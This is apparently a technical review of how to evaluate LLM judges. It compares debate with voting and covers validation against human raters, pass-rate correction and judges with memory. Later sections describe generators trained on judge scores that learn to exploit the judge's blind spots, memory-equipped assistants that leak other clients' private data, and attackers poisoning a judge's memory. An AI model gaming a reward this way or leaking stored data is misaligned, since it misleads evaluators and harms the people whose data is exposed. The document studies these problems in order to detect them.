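*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues for having judges debate. The judges see the whole discussion in each round and stop when they all agree or reach a limit, when the majority decides. On LLMBar, a test of choosing the answer that follows an instruction, debate beat a majority vote with all four models, by 1.0 to 4.1 points. Results on other tests were mixed. On BIG-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 0.8 points while Llama 3.1 8B lost 7.8.

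Hu and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, debate is more accurate than the vote taken before it starts. The proof does not compare debate with a larger vote that uses as much computation. It assumes that at least one judge begins with the right reading of the case, and that judges' responses are independent once the correct reading is fixed. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption can fail if judges copy each other or share strong biases.

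*Debate or Vote* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Across seven benchmarks, voting alone accounted for most of the gains usually credited to debate. It raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 72.1% to 76.9%. The explanation in *Debate or Vote* is that a model's belief in an answer behaves like a martingale, a process whose expected next value is its current value:

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1}\mid p_1,\dots,p_t]=p_t$$

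One proof models debate as a martingale, so a round can raise or lower the belief *p* in the right answer in any one case, but *p* stays the same on average. Hu and colleagues instead assume that the case itself favours the correct reading, so sound reasoning from one judge moves the others towards the truth.

Experiments with equal numbers of calls mostly favour voting over debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared a three-round debate between three small models with a vote among nine independent answers from one model. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three question-answering tests, but it had no advantage over the vote, which won by 2.3 points on a test of common sense. Debate did correct mistakes, and mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities. However, the debating models had to reread a growing transcript, so debate probably cost more than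 voting for the same number of calls.

*MADIAVE* (2025), which had GPT-4o infer product attributes that a listing only implies, is one counterexample. Debate scored 87.9% and voting 86.7% with ten calls each, compared with 85.7% for a single call. Debate's lead over voting was largest on household products, at 2.6 points. Perhaps debate helps when one model can point to a clue that the other missed. But this task and those in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* involve answering questions, not judging, so neither result necessarily carries over to judges.

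Laddha and colleagues tested both methods for judging. Their debates had three judges and up to five rounds of criticism, producing up to 18 verdicts per case. The best debate, among three copies of Qwen3-4B, scored 87.04%, while one Qwen3-4B alone scored 87.81%. The best debate between different models scored 3.29 points below its strongest member. Debate therefore did worse than a single judge despite using more computation. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" leaves little to discuss, so a confident wrong judge can persuade a correct one to change its answer. Open-ended judgements may give debaters more to discuss.

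### Why more judges add so little

Voting didn't help much in *SLMJury* either. The best three-judge panel reached 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Voting cancels mistakes only when judges make different ones. If each of *K* judges is wrong with probability ε, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, then the variance of the share of judges in error is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{K}\,\bigl[1+(K-1)\rho\bigr]$$

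A panel of *K* judges is equivalent to *K*/[1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] independent judges. The variance shrinks in proportion to the number of judges when their errors are independent (ρ = 0), but extra judges change nothing when the errors are identical (ρ = 1). A ρ of only about 0.44 makes nine judges equivalent to two, the numbers in the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026).

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar result with written criteria. On all seven datasets with ordered marks, the judges agreed with each other more than with the reference labels. Taking the median of four judges beat the most accurate one by at most 2.3 points.

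In the four-way comparison, repeated calls to one model may be an easy baseline to beat because they are likely to share most of that model's blind spots. An agent that beats this baseline by fetching a missing fact has done something voting can't. If the agent wins only by using several different models, a vote among those models is a fairer baseline.

### Does debate make biases worse?

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested whether discussion cancels the judges' biases. A judge model scores two answers, a critic challenges the scores, and the judge may revise them, for up to three rounds. In three tests, the researchers swapped the answers, padded one of them, or claimed that most people preferred one, none of which should affect the verdict. In a fourth, they asked the judge to reason through the task before looking at the answers. They measured how often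 the verdict stayed the same.

The first round of debate made verdicts less stable for every pairing of judge and critic. When DeepSeek-V3 debated itself on questions from MT-Bench, it kept its verdict 71.5% of the time when the answers were swapped, down from 82.1% without debate. Its consistency did not recover after two more rounds. The size of the drop depended on the critic. R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B fell from 77.2% to 59.4% with DeepSeek as its critic, but only to 75.4% with Llama 3.3 70B.

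Ma and colleagues call this bias amplification, which may be too strong. They encouraged the critic to disagree, which can make verdicts change at random even when the prompt stays the same. Rerunning the debate on unchanged prompts would show how much of the drop comes from this randomness. The test also measures only stability, so it doesn't show that accuracy fell.

Modifying the critic to ignore the order of the answers helped. GPT-4o-mini's consistency after the answers were swapped reached 83.1% after three rounds, compared with 79.3% without debate. An alternative to debate is to have one model read several independent verdicts and write its own, which seems safer than instructing a critic to object. That model's consistency was usually within about two points of a single judge's, but on one dataset, with four models supplying verdicts, GPT-4o-mini's rose from 79.3% to 85.4%.

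### Do stronger models need the agent less?

The best late-2026 evidence comes from software engineering. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan et al., 2026) compared two multi-agent judges with their base model, GPT-5.4-mini, working alone. In CodeVisionary, several agents write separate reports and then negotiate a score. SE-Jury combines independent verdicts from different judging strategies. The scale below puts random scoring at 0 and agreement between human raters at 1, and gives more weight to items on which people agree.

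| Item and criterion | GPT-5.4-mini alone | CodeVisionary | SE-Jury | Claude Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries, content | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Java summaries, conciseness | -0.32 | 0.05 | -0.97 | -0.32 |
| Java summaries, fluency | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Python summaries, content | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Python summaries, conciseness | 0.12 | 0.49 | -0.69 | 0.32 |
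| Python summaries, fluency | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Commit messages, what changed | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Commit messages, why it changed | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Code readability | 0.99 | 1.13 | 1.09 | 0.85 |

CodeVisionary beats its base model on six of the nine criteria, and SE-Jury does so on four. CodeVisionary's gains are clearest for conciseness, but it does worse on fluency in both languages. The readability scores are not very informative, because people agreed so weakly on readability that random and human scoring are close. Neither method gave a consistent gain, although both needed more than ten rounds of interaction per item and so used much more computation than the single judge.

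Claude Opus 4.8 alone beats CodeVisionary on six of the nine criteria. A team could therefore do as well by paying for a stronger model as by building an agent around a small one. It is unknown whether CodeVisionary would improve Opus's results, because He and colleagues considered that test too expensive.

Other results differ on whether stronger models benefit less from added help. CIGEval's tools helped a small vision model far more than they helped GPT-4o, and on AJ-Bench Gemini 3 Pro without tools came close to the best agent. But in Hu, Tan and colleagues' experiments on BIG-Bench, JudgeBench and LLMBar, debate improved on voting more for Gemini 2.0 Flash, their strongest model, than for Qwen or Llama. A stronger model may need less help noticing details in its input but make better use of objections.

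As models improve, the agent's advantage over a single call will probably shrink where the agent mainly makes the model examine more closely the material it already has, but last longer where the agent retrieves new information.

### Spending a fixed budget

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team has 10,000 generated images to pass or fail and up to $1,000 to spend. A single model call costs 1 cent per image and is right 80% of the time. The agent costs 10 cents per image and is right 86% of the time. A human label costs $1 per image, and we assume for simplicity that it is always right.

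To find doubtful cases, the team can call the model twice. Suppose the two verdicts differ on 2,000 of 10,000 images. One of the two must be right, so a single call would get half of these wrong. On the other 8,000, the verdicts agree but are wrong on 1,000. The agent is right on 70% of the disputed images and 90% of the rest.

| Plan | Cost | Wrong verdicts left | Cost per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
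| One call for every image | $100 | 2,000 | |
| Agent for every image | $1,000 | 1,400 | $1.50 |
| One call for every image, plus 900 random human labels | $1,000 | 1,820 | $5.00 |
| Two calls for every image, agent for disputed ones | $400 | 1,600 | $0.75 |

Using the agent only for disputed images is the best value. Extending it to the other 8,000 images would cost another $800 and remove 200 errors, or $4 per error. The team could instead spend the rest of the $1,000 on human labels. If people label 667 of the disputed images and the agent grades the other 1,333, about 1,400 errors remain, the same as when the agent grades every image. The team can also reuse the 667 human-graded cases as examples.

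The result depends on the two calls differing when the model is likely to be wrong. Suppose the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the calls differ on only 400 images. If the agent is still right on 70% of those, the plan removes 80 errors for an extra $140, or $1.75 each, and running the agent on every image becomes the better value. This is a realistic concern, given how many of GPT-4.1's consistent verdicts were wrong in Jwa and colleagues' tests. Finding the images on which the calls differ also accounts for half of the $400 cost here.

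*JuryProbe* (2026) treats agreement among judges as unreliable when they tend to miss the same false claims, and checks the riskiest acceptances against outside evidence. Choosing which cases to debate seems harder. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) used three independent votes to decide when to debate, and could identify cases where debate was safe but not those where it would help.

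The best plan also depends on what the team wants to know. If it needs only the share of images that pass, not a verdict on each one, it could estimate that share to within about 3 percentage points by having people label 900 randomly chosen images. An estimate based on the agent's verdicts could be off by as much as 14 points if all 1,400 of its errors went in the same direction.

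## How to validate a judge with skills and memory

In the budget example, we assumed that human labels are always right. But raters disagree, and the only standard for something like the mood of an image is what people say about it. Validating a judge therefore starts with checking the human ratings, because a problem in them affects every later figure.

### A fair comparison with people

With GPT-5.4 as the judge, AtelierJudge's average Spearman correlation with expert ratings rises from 0.55 to 0.81 when it retrieves three human-graded cases for each submission. *AtelierEval* compares this with 0.83 for the experts themselves, so the judge seems to be only 0.02 below them.

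The two figures use different references, however. Three experts rated 360 submissions, and the judge's scores were compared with the mean of all three. For the human figure, each expert was left out in turn and apparently compared with the mean of the other two. The judge therefore had the easier test, because raters' individual quirks cancel out more in a mean of three than in a mean of two.

A standard reliability calculation can illustrate the size of the difference. Assume that each expert's score is a shared view plus independent noise, and that any two experts correlate at *r*. One expert's correlation with the mean of *k* others is then

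$$r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}}$$

If the formula gives 0.83 for *k* = 2, then *r* is about 0.78. For *k* = 3 it gives 0.85, which is 0.04 above the judge's 0.81 and makes the gap twice the published one. This is approximate because the formula is meant for ordinary correlations, not rank correlations. The same reasoning applies to the average error. The published figures are 0.33 points for the judge and 0.29 for the experts, but the experts' error would be about 0.27 against a mean of three.

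A judge can score above 0.85. Under the same assumptions, a judge that gave the experts' shared view with no noise would reach 0.96. A judge can therefore score higher than a typical expert just by being more consistent.

### How precise is 0.81?

A common approximation for the 95% interval around a correlation *r* from *n* cases is

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

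For 0.81 and 360 cases, the interval runs from 0.77 to 0.84.

The true interval is harder to work out because 0.81 is an average of separate correlations, one for each of the four prompt ratings and four image ratings. AtelierJudge doesn't rate image quality on imitation tasks, so the image correlations come from at most 240 cases. A single correlation of 0.81 from 240 cases would have an interval of 0.76 to 0.85. Averaging eight correlations reduces the uncertainty, but less than if they were independent, because they share submissions and experts. An average can also hide a weak correlation. For example, seven correlations of 0.85 and one of 0.53 would average 0.81.

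A bootstrap accounts for the overlap. It draws 360 tasks at random from the original 360, allowing repeats, then recalculates all eight correlations and their average. It does this thousands of times, and the spread of the averages gives the interval. The same draws can give an interval for the gap between the judge and a left-out expert, which is more useful than checking whether two separate intervals overlap. But a bootstrap over tasks doesn't show how the results would change with three different experts.

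### When experts disagree for good reasons

Suppose three experts rate the café banner's mood 2, 2 and 5. The mean is 3, so a judge that returns 3 has no error, even though no expert gave that score. Averaging treats the 5 as noise whether it was a slip or that expert cares more about warmth than about the 1950s advertisement style.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call a rating task indeterminate when an item can have more than one correct rating. They compare forced choice, where raters give one answer, with response sets, where raters give every answer they find reasonable. If two raters both find "yes" and "no" reasonable, they may choose differently under forced choice and appear to disagree, even though they see the item the same way.

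Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices lose this information even when raters make no mistakes, unless there is an option for every combination of reasonable answers. For a yes/no question, that means adding a "maybe" for when both answers are reasonable. In their simulations, one rating per item with all the options worked as well for choosing a judge as three ratings per item without them.

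The missing information can reverse a ranking of judges. Guerdan and colleagues compared five models from 2024 or earlier on comments that people had rated for toxicity. One option in their data combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so they had to assume how many people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 61% of people's decisions about which comments to remove, and Mistral Small matched 6%. If 30% would have, Claude matched 55% and Mistral 84%. Claude agreed best with the most common human answer in both cases, so anyone using the usual test would have chosen it either way.

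For images, raters could mark every score they would accept, such as 3 or 4 for mood. The judge's score can then count as acceptable if enough raters included it. When raters split clearly by group, such as designers and customers, reporting the judge's agreement with each group is better than reporting its agreement with an average that represents neither.

### Could the judge replace one of the raters?

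*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a statistical test of whether a judge is good enough to replace a human rater, which a correlation of 0.81 doesn't establish. The test needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items, and checks whether the judge represents the group of raters at least as well as the individual raters do.

The test leaves out one rater at a time and compares both that rater and the judge with the remaining raters. Suppose it leaves out expert A. On one image, expert B gives 3, expert C gives 4, A gives 5 and the judge gives 4, so the judge is closer to B and C than A is. Suppose that over 100 images, the judge is closer on 30, A is closer on 22 and they tie on 48. Ties count for both, so the judge is at least as good as A on 78% of images, and A is at least as good as the judge on 70%.

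With ρ for these shares, the test looks for evidence that

$$\rho_{\text{judge}}>\rho_{\text{expert}}-\varepsilon$$

where ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper than a person. If ε is 0.1, the judge passes against A, with a p-value of about 0.007. If ε is 0, it doesn't, because an 8-point lead on 100 images could easily be chance (p is about 0.13). The allowance decides the result here, so researchers should set it before they see the data.

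The test then repeats the comparison for B and C and corrects for running several related tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half the raters, here two of three. Using this test on AtelierJudge would remove the mismatch between 0.81 and 0.83, because the judge and the left-out expert would both be compared with the same two people.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four prompting methods on ten datasets. At least one combination passed on nine of the ten. Requiring only one to pass is a generous standard, since they tried up to 24 combinations on each dataset.

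The original test requires the same people to rate every item, which rarely happens in large image studies. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much the agreement within the group changes. It repeats this on many random samples of the items. By default, the judge passes if the test shows that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%.

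Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs (35%). With each model's best prompting method, they passed in 47%. About 100 items were often enough. The judges were single calls or votes over several prompts, so the results don't show how often agent judges would pass.

In the CIFAR-10H dataset, people name the object in a small picture, and a separate answer key makes it possible to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

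The test means little when people hardly agree with each other. On two datasets of preferences between generated images, human agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.12. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2, which would rule out both image datasets. The test is much stricter when people agree closely. On Flickr8k-Expert, where experts rated image captions, agreement was 0.87 among people and 0.85 when the group included Gemini 3.7 Flash, and no model passed.

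A pass also shows only that the judge fits the raters as a whole. In another simulation, the raters belonged to a larger and a smaller group with different views. Judges that followed the larger group passed at high rates, although they didn't represent the smaller one. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test within each group, which needs at least three ratings per item from every group.

### Correcting a pass rate

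Many judges give a yes-or-no verdict, and papers then report the share of items that passed. This share is usually biased, even when the judge is quite accurate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain the bias with two measures. Sensitivity is the share of good items that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad items that it fails. If θ is the true pass rate, the judge will on average report

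$$p=\theta\cdot\text{sensitivity}+(1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for θ gives the correction, which comes from a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Suppose a judge has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity and passes 60% of a generator's images. The corrected estimate of the share of good images is (0.60 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.50/0.85, or 58.8%. Out of 1,000 images, about 588 are good, and the judge passes 559 of them. It also passes 41 of the 412 bad ones, for a total of 600.

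The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. They wouldn't for a weak generator. If only 10% of its images were good, the same judge would pass 18.5%. The judge also understates the differences between generators, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.5.

Sensitivity and specificity are estimates, so the result should include their uncertainty. Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen images, of which about 118 are good and 82 bad, and the judge grades 1,000 others. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of about 5.5 points either way around 58.8%. Treating the judge as perfect would give a misleading margin of 3 points. Grading 10,000 images instead of 1,000 reduces the correct margin only to 4.3 points, because most of the uncertainty then comes from the human labels. Using only the 200 labels would give a margin of 6.8 points, so the judge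 helps only a little in this example.

*AtelierEval* reports accuracy and F1 for its checklist but not sensitivity and specificity, so its readers can't apply this correction. The correction also works only for totals, so it doesn't show which of the 600 images passed by mistake.

### When the correction makes things worse

The correction assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of errors on the new items as on the human-labelled ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this assumption for comparisons between two models. It measured a judge's quality with Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that ignores the content.

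On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 4 31B had a *J* of 0.53 when it judged answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.18 when it judged answers from Gemma 3 12B. On maths questions the values were close, at 0.67 and 0.64. In one of the biology comparisons, using a shared correction for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. In Fiedler's simulations, a shared correction was more biased than no correction when the judge was much better at judging one model than the other.

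The same thing could happen with images. Suppose 60% of an old generator's images are good and the judge has the error rates above. Only 55% of a new generator's images are good, but its mistakes are harder to see, so the judge's specificity on its images is only 70%. The judge passes 61% of the old generator's images and 66% of the new one's. Correcting both pass rates with the old error rates gives 60% and 66%, so the new generator appears to be 6 points better when it is actually 5 points worse.

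The remedy is to label some images from every generator and report *J* with its interval for each generator. This requires more labelling, but it is hard to avoid for a judge with memory, because a judge with many stored cases from the old generator may detect that generator's typical mistakes and miss the new one's.

### Keeping the memory out of the test

A judge can be tested on any items that weren't in its training data, but if it has memory, the test items also need to be separate from its stored cases. Test items and stored cases can overlap in several ways.

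| What to hold out | How to do it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Keep all submissions for one brief on the same side | Whether the judge has learned a standard or only how past answers to this brief scored |
| Generators | Store no images from the generators in the test | Whether the judge can grade unfamiliar styles and mistakes |
| Raters | Have different people grade the memory and the test | Whether the judge has learned one panel's habits |
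| Near-duplicates | Search the memory for close matches to each test item and remove them | Whether the judge is copying an old score |

AtelierJudge's test used new raters, but the same tasks and generators as those in its memory. The judge therefore couldn't simply copy the test scores, but the test doesn't show how well it would grade work from a brief or generator it has never seen.

Researchers could test the first of these without new ratings by stopping the judge from retrieving cases from the task it is grading, then recalculating the correlation. A correlation still close to 0.81 would suggest that the judge learns a general standard from the stored cases. If it fell sharply, most of the benefit probably came from having a graded answer to the same brief. The same method works for generators. It helps to run each holdout separately as well as all of them together, because a fall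 in the combined test could have any of these causes.

Near-duplicates are harder to define because the judge is supposed to retrieve similar cases. A good rule should remove anything that shares its answer with the test item, such as another image made from the same prompt, a cropped copy or a lightly reworded prompt, but keep a different café banner made for another client. The search has to cover prompts and images separately because two images can look unrelated and still come from the same prompt.

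Holding out whole tasks also affects how precise a test is. Suppose a test uses 360 images, nine from each of 40 briefs, and the judge's errors on images from the same brief correlate at 0.3. The 360 images then provide about as much information as 106 independent ones, and the interval around 0.81 widens to roughly 0.73 to 0.87. *AtelierEval* avoided this problem by testing one submission from each of its 360 tasks.

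Choosing the judge's settings also requires a separate set of cases. *AtelierEval* chose three retrieved cases and GPT-5.4 as the judge after comparing alternatives on the same 360 submissions it used for the final result. This probably inflated the result only slightly, since four retrieved cases did almost as well as three (0.78 against 0.79 with GPT-5.2). With dozens of settings to choose from, the effect could be much larger.

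### Checking the retrieved cases

A judge can score well overall even if its process doesn't work as intended. It might retrieve irrelevant cases and still give the right mark, or retrieve the right cases and just copy their marks. The easiest way to find out is to change the memory and see how the judge's marks change.

*AtelierEval* did some of this with GPT-5.2:

| Cases shown to the judge | Correlation with experts | Average error |
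|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Three at random | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| The same three every time, chosen to cover the scale | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| The three most similar | 0.79 | 0.34 |

The fixed cases provide about half of the gain in correlation. They can't be closely relevant to every submission, so this half probably comes from showing the judge how experts use the scale. The other half depends on finding similar cases.

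Another useful test would keep the similar cases but change their scores. If the judge's marks follow the false scores closely, it is copying them instead of comparing the images. Yao and colleagues found this kind of copying when they reversed the recorded decisions on refund claims. A careful judge's marks should shift a little, because the scores are evidence about the standard, but it shouldn't give a poor image a 5 just because the similar cases have a 5.

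People can also rate whether each retrieved case is relevant, without seeing its score or the judge's mark. Their ratings show whether the retrieval needs work because it returns irrelevant cases or the judge is marking wrongly because it uses relevant cases badly, which the final mark alone doesn't reveal.

The comparison without memory also has to be fair. *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 memory designs for agents while keeping everything else the same. In its tests of how much to retrieve, the version without memory received the same instructions, with an empty space where the retrieved text would go. Any difference in results therefore came from the retrieved text, not the wording around it.

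In that study, Qwen3-8B scored between 0.31 and 0.65 on questions about long conversations, depending on the memory design. No design was best on every task, and retrieving more entries helped with answering questions but hurt on tasks where the agent had to act. The agents weren't judges, but the result is a reason to test each skill's memory separately, since retrieving three cases may be right for rating mood but too many for rating defects.

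### Checking each step

To validate a judge's use of skills and tools, someone has to label its steps as well as its verdict. On a sample of cases, a person can record whether the judge checked the right thing, whether the check's result was correct, and whether the verdict followed from it. Shi and colleagues' analysis of DeepSeek's mistakes on AJ-Bench shows the value of labeling steps, since most of the mistakes came after the tool call.

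Correct verdicts need this inspection too. A judge might reject the café banner because it misread the lettering, when the lettering was fine and the problem was the colours. The correct verdict raises the judge's measured accuracy, but the judge would probably pass the next banner with the same colours.

Controlled edits are an easy way to test individual skills. For example, an evaluator could take a banner that meets every requirement and change "Fresh Coffee" to "Fresh Cofee". The banner should now fail the text check, and its other results should stay the same. If the composition mark also drops by a point, the skills aren't as separate as they look. Harmless edits, such as saving the image in another format, shouldn't change any result.

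The written reasons in a judge's memory should be used as evidence with some care. Experts decided the scores in AtelierJudge's memory, but GPT-5.2 wrote the explanations afterwards to justify those scores. Such an explanation can sound convincing without being the experts' actual reason. If the judge gives a similar explanation for a new image, that doesn't show it judged the image as the experts would have.

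You et al. also call for dedicated tests of how reliably agent judges seek evidence. For these tests, a judge must log every action it takes and every result it gets, because otherwise researchers can only check its final grade.

### Every memory update makes a new judge

Adding one case to a judge's memory can change which cases the judge retrieves, and therefore the scores it gives to images it has already graded. The updated judge may be better, but its scores aren't automatically comparable with the old ones, and the old validation results may no longer apply.

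A report should state which frozen version of the whole judge produced a score, including the model, the instructions for each skill, the stored cases, the embedding model (which turns cases into vectors for retrieval) and the number of cases retrieved. Replacing the embedding model alone can change the scores. When *AtelierEval* swapped its text embedding model for a much larger one but kept the same stored cases, the correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.74.

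Watching scores over time isn't enough to show what an update has changed. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on the mailbox of an employee at the energy company Enron, over the months when the company was heading for collapse. Unsafe replies kept rising as the assistant's memory grew, but they also rose for an assistant with no memory, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

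One study saved copies of an assistant's memory at different stages and tested each copy on the same set of requests. The tests did not change the memory, and an assistant with no memory answered the same requests for comparison, so any remaining trend had to come from the memory. Unsafe replies caused by memory tended to increase as more was stored.

A team could apply this method to a judge by keeping a few hundred images with human ratings and having every new version grade them without saving the results to its memory. Suppose version 1 gave an old generator a mean of 3.6 and version 2 gives a new generator 3.8. If version 2 also scores the human-rated images 0.25 points higher than version 1 did, the new generator's lead may not be real. Subtracting 0.25 is only a rough fix, because an update can raise scores for some kinds of images and lower them for others. Having version 2 regrade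 the old generator's images is safer.

Some differences between versions come from the judge's own inconsistency rather than its memory. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, measured how inconsistent judges are with themselves on text tasks and argue for using them with proper guidelines. A team should therefore run the old version several times to see how much its marks vary without an update. A shift of 0.05 after an update means little if two runs of the same version often differ by that much.

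Judges that learn while they grade also need several runs with the cases in different orders, because averaging repeated runs in one order can't reveal the effect of order. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' tests, order mattered less than the accumulated content. But it clearly affected the full version of Jwa and colleagues' note-taking judge, so researchers have to measure the effect for each judge.

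The fixed images also become a less reliable test with repeated use. If a team keeps only the updates that improve results on them, it gradually fits the judge to those images. A second set, used rarely and replaced from time to time, can show whether the improvements hold on other images.

### Whose standard is in the memory?

A judge may favour work from its own model family. AtelierJudge could do this because GPT-5.4 grades prompts that GPT-5.2 wrote, using explanations that GPT-5.2 also wrote. Experts set the stored scores, which should limit the problem. *AtelierEval* reports no significant bias of this kind, but its example is that GPT prompt writers did not gain unusually much with OpenAI's image generator. This tests how well models from the same company work together and doesn't show whether the judge scores their work too highly.

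A direct test would compare the judge's scores with people's scores separately for each prompt writer. Suppose the judge gives GPT's prompts a mean of 4.1 and people give them 3.9, while both give the other writers' prompts 3.7. The judge then overrates GPT's prompts by 0.2 points. Giving GPT's prompts the highest marks wouldn't by itself show bias, because they might be the best.

A judge's memory can also turn one panel's taste into a standard. Three experts, each with at least three years of research experience in image generation, graded AtelierJudge's stored cases. They kept a case only if their scores agreed closely and they could settle on a final mark. Otherwise, they discarded it and rewrote the prompt or made a new image. This makes the examples clearer, but it also removes the cases on which informed people differ, so the judge may grade similar pictures too confidently.

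Testing with new raters only helps if their taste is likely to differ from the first panel's. Three more image-generation researchers would probably share much of that panel's taste. A hotel chain that wants to use the judge for art prints would learn more from the ratings of its own designers and guests. If designers and guests want different things, a separate memory for each group may work better than one memory with averaged scores.

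### Privacy

Stored cases can contain private material, such as a client's unreleased campaign or a photo of a real person. The judge can reveal this material in ordinary use, without an attack. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe an assistant in a medical practice that stores notes about one patient's diabetes treatment. When another patient with diabetes asks about medication, the assistant includes those notes in its reply, even though every part of the system is working as designed. A judge could do the same by explaining that a new banner is weaker than a competitor's unpublished one.

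The simplest way to protect against leaks between clients is to keep a separate memory for each one. Teams can also test for leaks by putting a made-up name into a stored case and searching for it in the judge's comments on other clients' work. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used a similar method with agents that had access to files. They planted unique strings among the passwords and looked for them in the agents' replies, saved files and tool logs. Checking beyond the replies matters because an agent may leave a secret out of its reply but still write it to a file. Deleting a client's cases at its request is also a memory update, so the judge needs to grade the fixed images again afterward.

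### Training against the judge's scores

Developers also use judges' verdicts as rewards when they train other models. A judge's mistakes matter more here than in ordinary grading, because a generator in training tends to produce more of whatever scores well, including images that score well only because the judge erred. If the judge overlooks malformed hands in soft light, the generator may start making many softly lit images with malformed hands.

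The judge's error rates from before the training will then be out of date. Its specificity in particular is likely to fall, because the bad images that remain are the ones it can't recognise. The invented generator above, which looked 6 points better when it was 5 points worse, could result from such training. Correcting its pass rate with the old error rates would not reveal the problem.

People should therefore rate new images at several points during training. If the judge's scores keep rising while the human ratings stay flat, the generator is learning to raise its scores without making better images. A second judge can reveal this earlier, but only if it has a different base model and different stored cases. The final evaluation should use human raters, or a judge that was not used in training and that people have validated on the trained generator's images.

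People may also try to mislead a judge through the work they submit or the cases that enter its memory. Validation should include submissions designed to mislead it, and someone should review new cases before the judge can retrieve them.
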